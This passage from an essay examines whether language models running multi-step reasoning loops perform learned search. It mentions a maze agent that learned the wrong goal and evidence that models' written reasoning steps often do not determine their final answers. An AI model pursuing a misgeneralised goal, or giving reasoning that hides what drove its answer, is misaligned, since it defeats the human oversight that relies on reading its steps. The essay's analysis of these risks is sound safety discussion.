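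Anyone who replies that the algorithm lies in the loop also concedes that the system runs an algorithm. A system that tries several approaches to a proof, judges which are promising and keeps the one that works is running a search. Engineers may have built some of that search, such as the proof checker or the instruction to make several attempts. But when a model abandons one approach and tries another without being told to, training produced that part of the search.

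This matters for the safety concern about search. A proof checker applies a standard that people chose, but a model learns in training which approaches are promising. It could therefore favour the wrong thing, like the maze agent that learned to seek red objects instead of doors. That can happen even if each pass is a smooth comparison with familiar examples. Developers can read the steps of a written search, but the text may not show what determined the answer. In earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite, final answers often stayed the same after experimenters corrupted or removed the written steps.

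The kernel view is now only a claim about single forward passes. It could still help identify the individual steps that are unlike anything in training, where a long chain is most likely to break. But it no longer describes what the whole system can do. Similarly, each logic gate in a computer only looks up its output in a small table, with four entries for a two-input gate, yet the computer can run any program that fits in its memory.
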